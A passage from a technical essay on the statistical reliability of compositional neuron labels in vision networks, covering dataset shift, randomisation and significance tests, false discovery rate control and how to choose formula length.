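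A researcher can remove the dependence by setting the threshold on one group of photographs and scoring the formula on another. Alternatively, they can recompute the threshold in every bootstrap resample, which requires keeping the activations as well as the two totals for each photograph.

### Photographs from another source

More photographs reduce every error discussed so far, but the guarantee covers only new photographs from the same source. A million images from ADE20K would give a precise estimate of a formula's IoU on ADE20K but leave its IoU on other collections unknown.

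Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the source matters. They took a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and labelled its neurons with Network Dissection twice, once using ADE20K and once using the 10,103 images of Pascal, another part of Broden. Of the 123 neurons that scored above 0.04 on both, 60 received very different labels according to the main text, and 69 according to the appendix. Here are some of the neurons:

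| Neuron | Label and IoU on ADE20K | Label and IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 484 | water, 0.150 | water, 0.102 |
| 9 | plant, 0.082 | potted plant, 0.194 |
| 257 | tent, 0.042 | bus, 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table, 0.069 | horse, 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table, 0.193 | TV, 0.086 |

Some of the 60 or 69 changes may be due to chance, especially where the score is close to 0.04, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a neuron's score of 0.279 for "bus". Labelling the neurons on two random halves of ADE20K would show how many labels change when the source stays the same.

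Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the main cause is the different mix of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. Suppose, roughly, that a dog fills a tenth of any photograph it appears in. Dogs then cover 0.05% of ADE20K's locations, while the neuron's mask always covers 0.5%, so even a neuron that fires on every dog can't have an IoU above 0.10 for "dog". In Pascal, dogs cover 1.2% of locations, which raises the limit to 0.42. The same neuron could easily get the label "dog" in one dataset and a different label in the other.

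This also weakens one of their arguments. They considered whether the neurons with two labels respond to both concepts, and rejected this as the general explanation because only seven of the 69 scored above 0.04 for both. But a neuron can respond reliably to horses and still score below 0.04 for "horse" in a dataset with hardly any horses. Many of these neurons may well respond to both concepts, even if only one is detectable in each dataset.

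In a later experiment on open vocabularies with a bigger mismatch, La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K to explain the 2,048 neurons of a network trained to tell bird species apart. For the highest activations, the best-matching concepts included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are high for this field and would probably stay high on more ADE20K photographs, but they are of little use for understanding how the network classifies birds. In a study, 100 participants rated the relevance of the ADE20K explanations at 1.51 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for explanations from bird photographs and a list of bird-related concepts. The comparison changed both the images and the concepts, so it can't separate their effects.

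Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. To check the resemblance, they removed a scene network's final layer and trained a new one, on the probing images alone, to reproduce the original network's predictions. The new layer agreed with the original on 75.7% of test images for ADE20K and 63.7% for Pascal. Pascal has half as many images, which may account for part of the gap. Agreement was 89.3% for a bird network and photographs from its own dataset.

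## Could a search this large reach the same score by chance?

The earlier bounds limit how far a formula's score can be from its true value. Showing that a formula beats chance takes much less data, but the test has to account for the size of the search.

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, were concerned that the small IoU scores in this field might be random, so they included a significance test in their own method, INVERT. It also runs a beam search over logical formulas, but it usually averages each neuron's grid of activations, which leaves one number per image. It then scores a formula by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Take every pair of images in which one satisfies the formula and the other doesn't. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the image that satisfies the formula has the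 higher activation:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in the right order}}{n_1 n_0}$$

Here $n_1$ images satisfy the formula and $n_0$ do not. A perfect match scores 1, and an unrelated formula scores about 0.5.

If a formula has nothing to do with a neuron, the activations fall on the images as if someone had dealt them out at random. The AUC then averages 0.5, with a standard error of

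$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

The Mann–Whitney U test uses this distribution to calculate a p-value, the probability that an unrelated formula would score at least this far from 0.5. Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories such as "truck". For one neuron, a deliberately poor explanation had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's explanations all had p-values below 0.005.

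The test applies to one given concept. The descriptions of the test and the search algorithm include no correction for the number of formulas tried, so the p-value is computed as if the winning formula had been the only candidate. For a neuron unrelated to all 1,000 classes, each class's AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.041. The three highest would average about three standard errors above 0.5, so joining those classes by OR would give an AUC of about 0.62. If 150 images satisfied that formula, the p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

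### Beating chance with an uncertain score

Neuron 88 in the last pooling layer of a ResNet-18 passes even a strict correction. INVERT lets the user set the minimum share of images a formula must cover, and Bykov and colleagues report three formulas for this neuron at different minimums. The last two columns are calculations from their figures, not published results.

| Formula | Images covered | AUC | Standard errors above 0.5 | AUC guaranteed by the union bound |
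|---|---|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 150 | 0.960 | 19 | 0.65 |
| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 350 | 0.923 | 27 | 0.72 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 800 | 0.823 | 31 | 0.69 |

The Bonferroni correction, which is the union bound applied to p-values, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. INVERT can negate each concept and joins concepts with AND or OR, so its 1,473 concepts give about 10¹¹ three-concept formulas. A threshold of 0.05 therefore becomes 5 × 10⁻¹³. To meet it, a formula must score about 7.2 standard errors above 0.5, which is an AUC of 0.67 if the formula covers 150 images. The first formula is 19 standard errors above 0.5, too far for chance to explain.

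Its true AUC is much less certain. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for AUC if $u$ is the size of the smaller group, here 150 images. With 10¹¹ formulas and 95% confidence, the error could be as large as 0.31, so the union bound guarantees an AUC of only 0.65. A sharper inequality, which uses the low variance of scores near 1, raises this to about 0.72. If someone had chosen the formula in advance, the sharper inequality would guarantee about 0.90.

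Unrelated formulas have AUCs close to 0.5, so a formula with a true AUC of 0.72 would still be far outside their range. The test shows that the neuron responds to these vehicles in some way, but not how well the formula describes that response.

The table also shows why a p-value is a poor measure of quality. The third formula has the lowest AUC but the strongest evidence against chance, because it covers more images. For a category covering 10,000 images, an AUC of 0.507 would pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level.

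A formula that covers few images can be a loose match for a neuron even with an AUC of 0.96. Here, about 4% of the other photographs, or nearly 2,000, rank above a typical photograph of a truck or recreational vehicle, and only 150 photographs satisfy the formula.

Bykov and colleagues also provide better evidence by testing INVERT on output neurons, whose correct classes are known from training. INVERT identified the correct class for 73.2% of these neurons in ResNet-18 and 86.9% in DenseNet-161, compared with about 19% in both networks for Network Dissection. A significance test would hardly have helped find the remaining errors, because INVERT chooses a wrong label only if that label's AUC is at least as high as the correct label's.

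### Rerunning the search on scrambled data

IoU has no ready-made equivalent of the Mann–Whitney test, but the idea of dealing out activations at random works for any score. It can also take account of the search. A randomisation test for one neuron runs as follows:

1. Run the search on the real data and record the best IoU, $S_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Reassign the neuron's activation masks at random among the photographs, moving each mask whole. The concept labels stay where they are.
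3. Run the entire search again on the scrambled data, with the same concepts, beam width and maximum length, and record the best IoU.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times. The $B$ recorded scores form the null distribution.
5. Calculate the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reruns that scored at least } S_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

If 4 of 999 reruns reach the real score, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The formula adds 1 to both counts because, if the neuron is unrelated to the labels, the real arrangement is one more random arrangement. Its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B + 1$ scores. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, the test is valid for any number of reruns, but the p-value can't be lower than $1/(B + 1)$.

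Rerunning the search accounts for the number of formulas and the correlations between their scores, so neither has to be calculated separately. Each rerun uses the real concept masks, so "river" overlaps "water" exactly as much as before, and rare concepts remain rare. The beam search also selects formulas anew in each rerun, so the null distribution includes the effect of using the data to guide the search.

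The Bonferroni correction becomes too strict when scores are correlated. Suppose a search picks the best of 1,000 formulas, none of which is related to the neuron. The errors in their scores are normal, and every pair has the same correlation. The table gives the chance that the chosen formula passes a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Correlation between scores | No correction | Bonferroni | Rerunning the search |
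|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 1.7% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 0.14% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.005% | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.9, Bonferroni requires a score 3.9 standard errors above chance, although about 2.6 would be enough to keep false alarms at 5%. It therefore rejects many real matches. The randomisation test finds the right threshold without anyone knowing the correlation. (With few reruns, that threshold is noisy, so the test detects weak matches less reliably.)

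The test applies only to the formula's overall score. Neuron 483's formula could pass because of "water" alone, even if the search had added "river" and "blue" by chance.

### Why the masks must stay whole

Shuffling individual pixels would be simpler but would give a badly wrong result, because it breaks up the clumps in a neuron's activations and so removes most of the luck that the test is supposed to measure.

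The scene concept "canal" has ten photographs of 12,544 pixels each. If the neuron is on at 0.5% of all pixels and we shuffle them one by one, about 630 canal pixels will be on, and almost never fewer than 550 or more than 700. Now suppose the neuron's real mask fills half of each of about 200 photographs in ADE20K and is off in the rest. If we shuffle whole masks instead, there is a 10% chance that at least one of the 200 lands on a canal photograph. That photograph would have 6,272 pixels on, ten times the usual total for all ten photographs under pixel shuffling. With a hundred scenes this rare, about ten would get such a match in every rerun, and the search would find them. A null distribution from shuffled pixels contains no such matches, so nearly any neuron would appear to beat chance.

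Neuroscientists have a similar problem with recordings, in which each moment resembles the one before. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding what brain cells respond to, checks for false discoveries while keeping recordings intact. One version of the check shifts an animal's whole record of behaviour in time against its brain activity, wrapping the end around to the start. Another pairs one mouse's brain activity with the behaviour of a different mouse from the same day.

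Moving whole masks preserves each mask's size, shape and position in the frame. Position matters because sky is usually at the top of a photograph. A neuron that fires near the top of every image, whatever is there, will also overlap with "sky" in the scrambled data, so firing there is not enough to pass the test.

The shuffle breaks the link between the neuron and the type of scene. If a neuron fires in all sorts of bedrooms, a formula such as "pillow AND NOT lamp" could beat chance simply because pillows are in bedrooms. To test for a more specific response, we could exchange masks only between photographs of the same type of scene, although types with only a few photographs leave little to shuffle. According to *Monte Carlo testing* (2026), some genetic studies similarly shuffle traits only among people of similar ancestry, because a full shuffle would create unrealistic populations. The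 simple p-value remains valid when the groups are fixed. If each photograph instead has its own overlapping set of permitted partners, the test needs a modification. *Monte Carlo testing* provides one for limits on how far an observation may move.

Broden needs some restriction on where masks can move in any case, because its source collections have different kinds of label. Moving a mask from a street photograph to a close-up of a texture would compare it with labels it could never have matched, which would make the null scores too low. Masks from photographs of the same building should also move together. The same applies to the three sentence pairs that share a premise in the language experiment.

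### How long the reruns take

La Rosa and Gilpin timed their faster beam search at 123 seconds per neuron on Broden, with formulas of up to three concepts and a beam width of five. At that speed, 999 reruns would take about 34 hours for one neuron on one graphics card. The original beam search took 5,929 seconds per neuron, so the same test would take 69 days. On the version of ADE20K without overlapping labels, the faster search took under 12 seconds per neuron, so the test would take about three hours.

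The figure of 34 hours is probably a little low. The fast search saves time by ruling out formulas that cannot beat the current best, which is harder on scrambled data because they have no clear best formula. But longer formulas needn't take much longer to search. On ADE20K, raising the maximum length from three to ten increased the time from 0.19 to 0.28 minutes per neuron. Reruns are independent, so a hundred machines can share them.

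For a layer of 512 neurons, 999 reruns each would take two years on one card. A faster option is to run two reruns for every neuron and pool the results, which gives 1,024 null scores in 35 hours. Pooling is reasonable because the threshold makes every neuron's mask cover the same fraction of locations, 0.5%, and the concepts are the same for every neuron.

However, neurons with equal area can differ in how likely they are to score well by chance. One neuron may fill half of 200 photographs while another marks a small spot in 4,000. The first is far more likely to have a large accidental match with a rare scene, so a pooled null distribution would be too lenient for it and too strict for the second. I would group the neurons by the number of photographs in which they are active, and pool only within groups. Any neuron close to the significance threshold could then get its own full set of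 reruns.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Scrambled masks test only whether a neuron has any relation to the labels. A neuron in a network with random weights can pass this test, because it still computes something from the image. For example, it may respond to dark areas and so have a real, repeatable overlap with "black". To claim that a neuron learned its concept through training, we have to compare it with neurons in untrained networks.

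*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such comparisons. The test uses the same p-value formula, but each rerun applies the interpretability method to a fresh network of the same design with random weights. The paper applies the test to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a layer's activations. Using the language model BERT and 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer predicted whether a sentence was positive much better than guessing. However, their performance on each layer was statistically indistinguishable from that of probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. When probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from their randomised counterparts.

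A third experiment, in which probes on the language model Pythia-160m estimated the location of places from their names, suggests why. The model's input layer alone, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing those numbers through randomised layers reduced the figure to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers clearly beat this baseline, so they had added something. Comparing them with guessing would have counted all the information already in the input as their contribution. The paper also cautions that a layer that fails to beat the baseline may still contain the information.

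For images, colour is the obvious property already present in the input. La Rosa and colleagues ran their own formula search on untrained networks and got much the same few labels for many neurons. These were mostly colours joined by OR, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or colours mixed with general concepts such as "sky". They call these default labels, meaning the labels the search returns when activations are random.

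They then looked for default labels in trained networks. Their method divides each neuron's activations into five ranges and searches for a separate formula for each. In a trained ResNet-18, formulas for the lowest range had a mean IoU of 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest. But 93% of the formulas for the lowest range were default labels, compared with none for the highest. Ranking by IoU alone would have put the least informative formulas first, because the lowest range covers much more of each image and a formula that is true nearly everywhere can score well on it.

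This comparison of labels doesn't give a p-value for any formula. A significance test would more naturally compare whole layers than single neurons, because an untrained network has no counterpart to the trained network's neuron 483. We could test whether the mean IoU of 0.099 that Mu and Andreas report for 512 neurons exceeds the means for the same layer in 19 untrained copies. With the faster search and formulas of up to three concepts, 19 copies would take about two weeks on one card and allow a p-value as low as 0.05.

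### Testing every neuron in a layer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

Correcting for the search within each neuron doesn't prevent false positives across neurons. If all 512 neurons in a layer were unrelated to the labels, about 26 would still have p-values below 0.05. The expected number of false positives grows with the number of tests. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) looks for connections among 80 neurons, which have 6,320 possible directed connections. If none of these connections existed, testing each at the 5% level would produce about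 316 false positives on average.

Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. For 512 neurons, each p-value must be at most 0.05/512, or about 0.0001. A randomisation test needs at least 10,239 reruns per neuron to produce a p-value that low. On one card, this would take about 20 years for the layer, or two weeks if all the neurons shared a null distribution.

For a claim about the whole layer, keeping false positives to a small share of the reported neurons is usually enough. The false discovery rate is the average of that share over repeated studies, counting it as zero when a study reports no neurons. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) proposes this rate as a reliability standard for automated searches for unusual behaviour in AI models.

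The usual way to control the rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies to p-values from randomisation tests. Sort the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest and find the largest $j$ for which

$$p_{(j)} \leq \frac{j}{m}\,q$$

Researchers then report the first $j$ neurons. If the p-values are independent, the false discovery rate is at most $q$. With $q$ = 0.05 and 512 neurons, a study that reports 300 of them can accept p-values up to 0.029, almost 300 times the Bonferroni threshold.

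The procedure also needs far fewer reruns if many neurons have real matches. The p-value can't go below $1/(B+1)$, so the condition above fails for small $j$. The last column is for the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which divides the right-hand side by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, or about 6.8 for 512 neurons.

| Reruns per neuron | Lowest possible p-value | Fewest neurons Benjamini–Hochberg can report | Fewest with the stricter version |
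|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 512 | none possible |
| 99 | 0.01 | 103 | none possible |
| 999 | 0.001 | 11 | 70 |
| 10,239 | 0.0001 | 1 | 7 |

999 reruns are enough when dozens of neurons in a layer clearly match their formulas, but not when only one does.

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, encountered the limit on how small a p-value can be when they studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. They searched for the best-matching pair of neuron and medical concept and, unlike Bykov and colleagues, applied a Bonferroni correction over every pair. The best pair was significant in two of four hospital prediction tasks. One of the two measures in their test ranks each neuron among all 2,304, so its p-value can't be below 1/2,304. The correction multiplies that p-value by twice the number of neurons times the number of concepts, which always gives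 more than 1, so this measure could never reach significance. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that the result in effect depends on the other measure. They also note that their test assumes independent scores, although the medical concepts form a hierarchy.

The stricter version of the false discovery procedure exists because neurons in a layer aren't independent either. They respond to the same photographs, and several may respond to the same thing. Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid under some kinds of positive dependence, but it is hard to prove that neurons in a real network meet that condition. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) assumes they do, then checks what the stricter version would change. In one set of experiments, only 254 of 2,707 findings survived the stricter version, all from the first step of training. They still supported a conclusion about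 early training but not one about a later stage.

A study that divides each neuron's activations into five ranges has 2,560 formulas to test instead of 512. Testing at the 5% level would produce an average of 128 false positives if no formula were related to its neuron's activations, and a Bonferroni correction would require 51,199 reruns for each formula. Each range also needs its own null distribution, since an IoU of 0.27 can be common by chance in the lowest range but rare in the highest.

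Which correction to use depends on the claim. A false discovery rate of 5% is reasonable for estimating how many neurons in a layer match some formula. Among 400 reported neurons, about 20 would be false positives on average, and these are more likely to be among the weakest matches than the strongest. If a researcher scans the layer and publishes one striking neuron, the Bonferroni threshold is safer, because the concern is whether this particular neuron is a false positive.

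## How can held-out images or a length penalty set the formula's length?

A formula can beat chance because of its first concept alone, so a significance test can't determine how many concepts to keep. Researchers usually fix the maximum length by hand. La Rosa and Gilpin say the limit is typically three to ten concepts and is meant to keep formulas readable. A readable formula can still contain concepts that matched by luck, and the sample IoU can't reveal them because it never falls as the maximum length grows. We can instead score the formulas on photographs that the search hasn't used, or subtract from the sample IoU a penalty that grows with length.

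### Three groups of photographs

The held-out procedure for one neuron runs as follows:

1. Divide the photographs at random into a search group, a selection group and a test group. Keep each photograph whole, because locations in the same photograph aren't independent.
2. Set the neuron's threshold on the search group and run the search there for every maximum length from one to ten. This gives ten winning formulas.
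3. Compute each winner's IoU on the selection group, with the same threshold, and choose the length that scores highest.
4. Compute the chosen formula's IoU on the test group, once, and report that number.

A beam search passes through every shorter length on its way to ten, so a single run gives all ten winners.

The IoU on the selection group can fall as formulas get longer. If neuron 483 avoids blue water only in the photographs that the search used, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" will probably score lower on the selection group than "water OR river". If the neuron avoids blue water in general, the longer formula should still score higher. This comparison can distinguish real structure from overfitting, which a plot of sample IoU against length can't do.

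The test score needs no correction for the size of the search, because the test photographs aren't used to choose the formula. Suppose the union of neuron and formula holds 10,000 independent locations, 2,000 of them in the test group. For a fixed formula, Hoeffding's inequality then limits the error to 0.030 with 95% confidence. The union bound for formulas of up to ten concepts gave 0.065 using all 10,000 locations.

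Using the selection group to pick the best of ten formulas introduces a little selection bias. If the group holds 1,000 of the locations, an IoU of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.0095, and the best of ten tied, independent formulas would score about 0.015 too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because winners of neighbouring lengths often share most of their concepts. But it is still large compared with gains of 0.01 per concept, so the published score should come from the test group. A common precaution against choosing too long a formula is to take the shortest one whose score is within one standard error of the best.

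### What the split costs

Splitting the data leaves fewer photographs for the search, which makes overfitting worse. Searching on 70% of the photographs increases the standard errors by about 20%. A researcher can rerun the search on all the photographs after choosing the length, but the test score was measured on the old formula, not the new one.

Choosing the formula's length on held-out images is least reliable for rare concepts. Under a 70-10-20 split, a scene with ten photographs, the minimum in Broden, would have on average seven in the search group, one in the selection group and two in the test group. There is a 35% chance that the selection group gets none. Adding "OR canal" then changes nothing in that group, so the longer and shorter formulas tie, and a sensible rule keeps the shorter one. If the group gets one canal photograph, the choice depends on that photograph alone, so the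 formula for a neuron that does respond to half of all canals would lose the concept about half the time. For a scene with 38 photographs, Broden's average, the chance of having none in the selection group is only 2%.

We can spread each scene's photographs evenly over the groups, so that the selection group has at least one of each scene. Doing the same for a thousand objects, parts and colours at once is much harder, because most photographs contain several of them.

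Cross-validation makes better use of rare concepts because every canal photograph outside the test group counts towards the choice of length. All the non-test photographs are divided into five parts. The search runs on four parts, and its ten winners are scored on the fifth. This repeats until each part has been used once for scoring. IoU is a ratio of totals, so the score is the sum of the intersections from all five parts divided by the sum of the unions.

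The result describes the procedure "search with a maximum length of four" rather than a single formula, because the five searches may return different formulas. After choosing the length, the researcher reruns the search on all five parts and scores the resulting formula on the test group. Five searches for each of 512 neurons take only about 12 hours at 0.28 minutes per search, the time La Rosa and Gilpin's faster beam search needs per neuron for length ten on ADE20K.

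### Using the same held-out images repeatedly

If a researcher dislikes a formula's score on the test group, edits the list of concepts and searches again, the same group is no longer a clean test of the new formula, because the test photographs influenced the edits.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how misleading held-out accuracy can be when the held-out examples also helped choose the classifier. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both groups and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier by a simple vote. Its accuracy on the held-out examples was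 over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Each attribute had a tiny accidental advantage, and the vote combined 500 of them. Dwork and colleagues note that neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap fixes this problem.

A fixed list of candidates, even a long one, is much less risky than letting a held-out score affect which formula comes next. Ten winners for each of 512 neurons make 5,120 formulas, all determined by the search group alone. Taking a union bound over all 5,120 instead of ten raises the error bound by only about 43%.

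Dwork and colleagues propose the Thresholdout algorithm for this situation. The analyst never sees the held-out data directly. For each query, the algorithm compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and counts one overfit against a fixed limit. The number of held-out examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, provided few queries overfit. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

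I doubt that Thresholdout would help much with formula length. Dwork and colleagues treated scores within 0.04 of each other as close, so a reported score could be off by as much as the whole rise in mean IoU between length one and length ten. A finer tolerance needs far more data. For ten queries, an error of 0.02, 95% confidence and a budget of one overfit, their theorem requires about 26 million independent observations. An ordinary held-out group needs about 7,500 for ten formulas that nobody adjusts in response to their scores. Dwork and colleagues say that the theorem's settings aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. The theorem is stated for averages, so IoU would first have to be rewritten as a question about an average.

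Their other method, SparseValidate, is easier to adapt. It gives only yes/no answers, such as whether a formula's IoU on the test group is at least 0.1. Twenty answers can form at most $2^{20}$ different sequences, so a union bound over those sequences covers any formula the researcher chooses next. With 2,000 independent locations, the error limit rises from 0.030 to 0.066. If the researcher stops after the second failed check, only 211 sequences are possible, and the limit is 0.048.

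*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows at most with the square of the held-out set's size. It offers an alternative for confirming hypotheses just before publication that works for a much more general class of them. For a single layer of neurons, though, the simplest protection is not to use the test group until every other choice is final.

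### Held-out scores in published work

No published study appears to report the held-out IoU of searched neuron formulas by length or by beam width. Mu and Andreas measured their mean IoUs of 0.059 and 0.099 on the same photographs they used for the search. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses an out-of-sample test set, but for the reverse task of predicting a property of the input from a few neurons.

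The closest working example uses weighted sums instead of logical formulas. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a neuron by an expression such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, which predicts its average activation on an image. They fit the weights on 70% of the probing images. At each step they try the ten most promising remaining concepts, and add the best one only if it raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations on another 10% by more than 0.02. The final score is the correlation on the remaining 20%, where a separate image-and-text model judges which concepts are present.

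This rule gave different lengths for different networks. With human labels as concepts, the average formula length was 4.7 for a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, 7.6 for a network trained on small images of everyday objects, and 1.5 for one of the vision transformers (a newer type of image network).

Oikarinen and Weng also tried fixed lengths on a ResNet-50, which gives a rare look at how held-out scores change with length:

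| Source of concept labels | Four concepts | Five concepts | Length set by the 0.02 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.296 | 0.314 | 0.292 (average length 4.4) |
| Labels from a model | 0.355 | 0.377 | 0.377 (average length 4.7) |

The fifth concept raised the mean correlation on new images by about 0.02 in both rows, so on average it captured something real. The 0.02 rule had no clear advantage over a fixed length. Oikarinen and Weng call the comparison mixed, but they prefer the rule because it gives simple neurons short descriptions. These results make it more plausible that some of the gain from longer logical formulas is also real. However, logical formulas combine concepts differently, and their search covers far more candidates.

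*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests an explanation on new images that a text-to-image model generates from it. The test checks whether the neuron responds more strongly to these images than to ordinary validation photographs. For INVERT, the formula search by Bykov and colleagues, the average AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 across six networks, while random explanations of output neurons scored slightly below 0.5. But Kopf and colleagues limited INVERT to formulas of length one, so the results support single-concept explanations and don't show how long a formula should be.

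### Choosing the length without a split

A penalty lets us use all the photographs for both the search and the choice of length. The Occam bound supplies one if each of $K$ lengths gets an equal share of the failure probability $\delta$. With $N_k$ formulas of exactly $k$ concepts and the IoU error that Yan and colleagues derive, the allowed error at length $k$ is

$$\varepsilon_k = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N_k + \ln(2K/\delta)}{2u}}$$

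where $u$ is the number of independent locations in the union. Let $S_k$ be the best sample IoU at length $k$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the population IoU of every length's winner is at least its guaranteed score, $S_k - \varepsilon_k$. We then choose the length with the highest guaranteed score. This method is known as structural risk minimisation.

The guarantee survives the choice because it holds for all the lengths at once. It also limits how much we can lose. Let $\mu_{\text{chosen}}$ be the chosen formula's population IoU and $\mu^*_k$ the highest population IoU at length $k$. Then for every $k$,

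$$\mu_{\text{chosen}} \;\geq\; S_k - \varepsilon_k \;\geq\; \mu^*_k - 2\varepsilon_k$$

The first step holds because no length has a higher guaranteed score than the chosen one. The second step holds for the same reason as the corollary of Yan and colleagues, and it also assumes that the search finds the highest sample score. Because a short formula has a small $\varepsilon_k$, a long formula can't be chosen over a much better short one.

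The table shows the method applied to published scores, with Broden's 1,198 concepts, ten lengths and 95% confidence. The first two rows use the means that Mu and Andreas report as if they were one neuron's scores. All the guaranteed scores are worked examples.

| Neuron | Length | Sample IoU | Guaranteed with 2,400 locations | With 10,000 | With 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.059 | 0.007 | 0.033 | 0.051 |
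| Average | 10 | 0.099 | below 0 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| 483 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.088 | 0.114 | 0.132 |
| 483 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.148 |
| 106 | 1 | 0.049 | below 0 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| 106 | 3 | 0.121 | 0.043 | 0.083 | 0.109 |
| 106 | 10 | 0.169 | 0.035 | 0.103 | 0.148 |

For the average neuron, the long and short formulas have almost the same guaranteed score at 10,000 locations. The long formula scores higher above about 10,100 locations, and the short one scores higher below that. If we didn't share $\delta$ among the lengths, the guaranteed scores at 10,000 locations would be 0.036 for the short formula and 0.034 for the long one, a slightly larger gap, but the guarantee would no longer cover the choice between them. With 100,000 locations, the long formula's score is clearly higher.

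For neuron 106, the sports-field neuron, the selected formula has all ten concepts with 10,000 locations and three with 2,400. For neuron 483, it is the three-concept formula with 10,000 locations and "water" alone with 2,400. Both of neuron 483's margins are under 0.01, so rounding in the published scores could reverse either result.

The choice of length also depends on which inequality supplies the penalty. Bernstein's inequality gives a smaller error margin when scores are small. With 10,000 locations, it guarantees the average neuron a score of 0.048 at length one and 0.064 at length ten, so the two lengths no longer tie and the long formula is clearly better. The number of locations above which the long formula has the higher guaranteed score drops from 10,100 to about 2,700. The earlier estimates for ADE20K fall on both sides of 2,700, ranging from 8,800 cells in the union to 2,400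 independent observations under an assumed correlation, so the penalty can't determine the length for the average neuron on these photographs.

Both penalties bound the worst plausible error rather than estimate the actual error, so they tend to choose formulas that are too short. Held-out images avoid this because they give a direct estimate of the formula's error. I would use held-out images when the concepts appear in hundreds of photographs, and a penalty when a split would leave only one or two photographs of a concept in the selection group.

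### Description length

Minimum description length is a related idea that measures both the formula and its errors in bits. Suppose we want to send someone the neuron's activation mask. We could send the mask itself, or send a formula and the corrections needed to recover the mask from it. The method chooses the formula that makes the total message shortest.

With 1,198 concepts, naming one takes about 10.2 bits and naming one of three connectives takes 1.6. Each extra concept therefore lengthens the formula's description by 11.8 bits, so it must shorten the rest of the message by more than that to be worth adding. Suppose a formula has an IoU of about 0.16, like that of neuron 483, and the neuron is on at 28% of the formula's locations and 0.36% of the others. Adding a concept by OR would cover ten new, independent locations. If the neuron is on at two of them, the addition saves about 9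 bits, which is too few. If the neuron is on at three, it saves about 16 bits, which is enough. A search that maximises the sample IoU would add the concept in both cases.

Description length is closely related to the length penalty. If no formula's code is the beginning of another's, weights of 2 to the power of minus each formula's length in bits sum to at most 1, so they are valid in the Occam bound. There, 11.8 bits add 8.2 to the logarithm, the same amount that one more concept adds when formulas are counted. But the two methods can favor different formulas, because the formula with the shortest message isn't always the one with the highest IoU. Description length is also sensitive to dependence between locations. Counting pixels as independent would multiply the savings by 256 while an extra concept still took 11.8 bits, so almost any lucky match would save more bits than the concept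 added.

### Detection accuracy as a stopping rule

Makinwa and colleagues use detection accuracy to set the formula's length. They take the images that contain what a formula describes and measure the fraction in which the neuron fires on it. If 100 photographs contain a tennis court and the neuron fires somewhere on the court in 80 of them, "tennis court" has a detection accuracy of 0.80. The score doesn't depend on how much of the court the neuron covers or how often it fires on other things.

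In ResNet-18, average detection accuracy generally fell as formulas grew from one concept to ten. The three-concept formula beat the single concept for 45% of neurons in ResNet-50 and 43% in DenseNet-161, similar to the share in ResNet-18, and for 61% in AlexNet.

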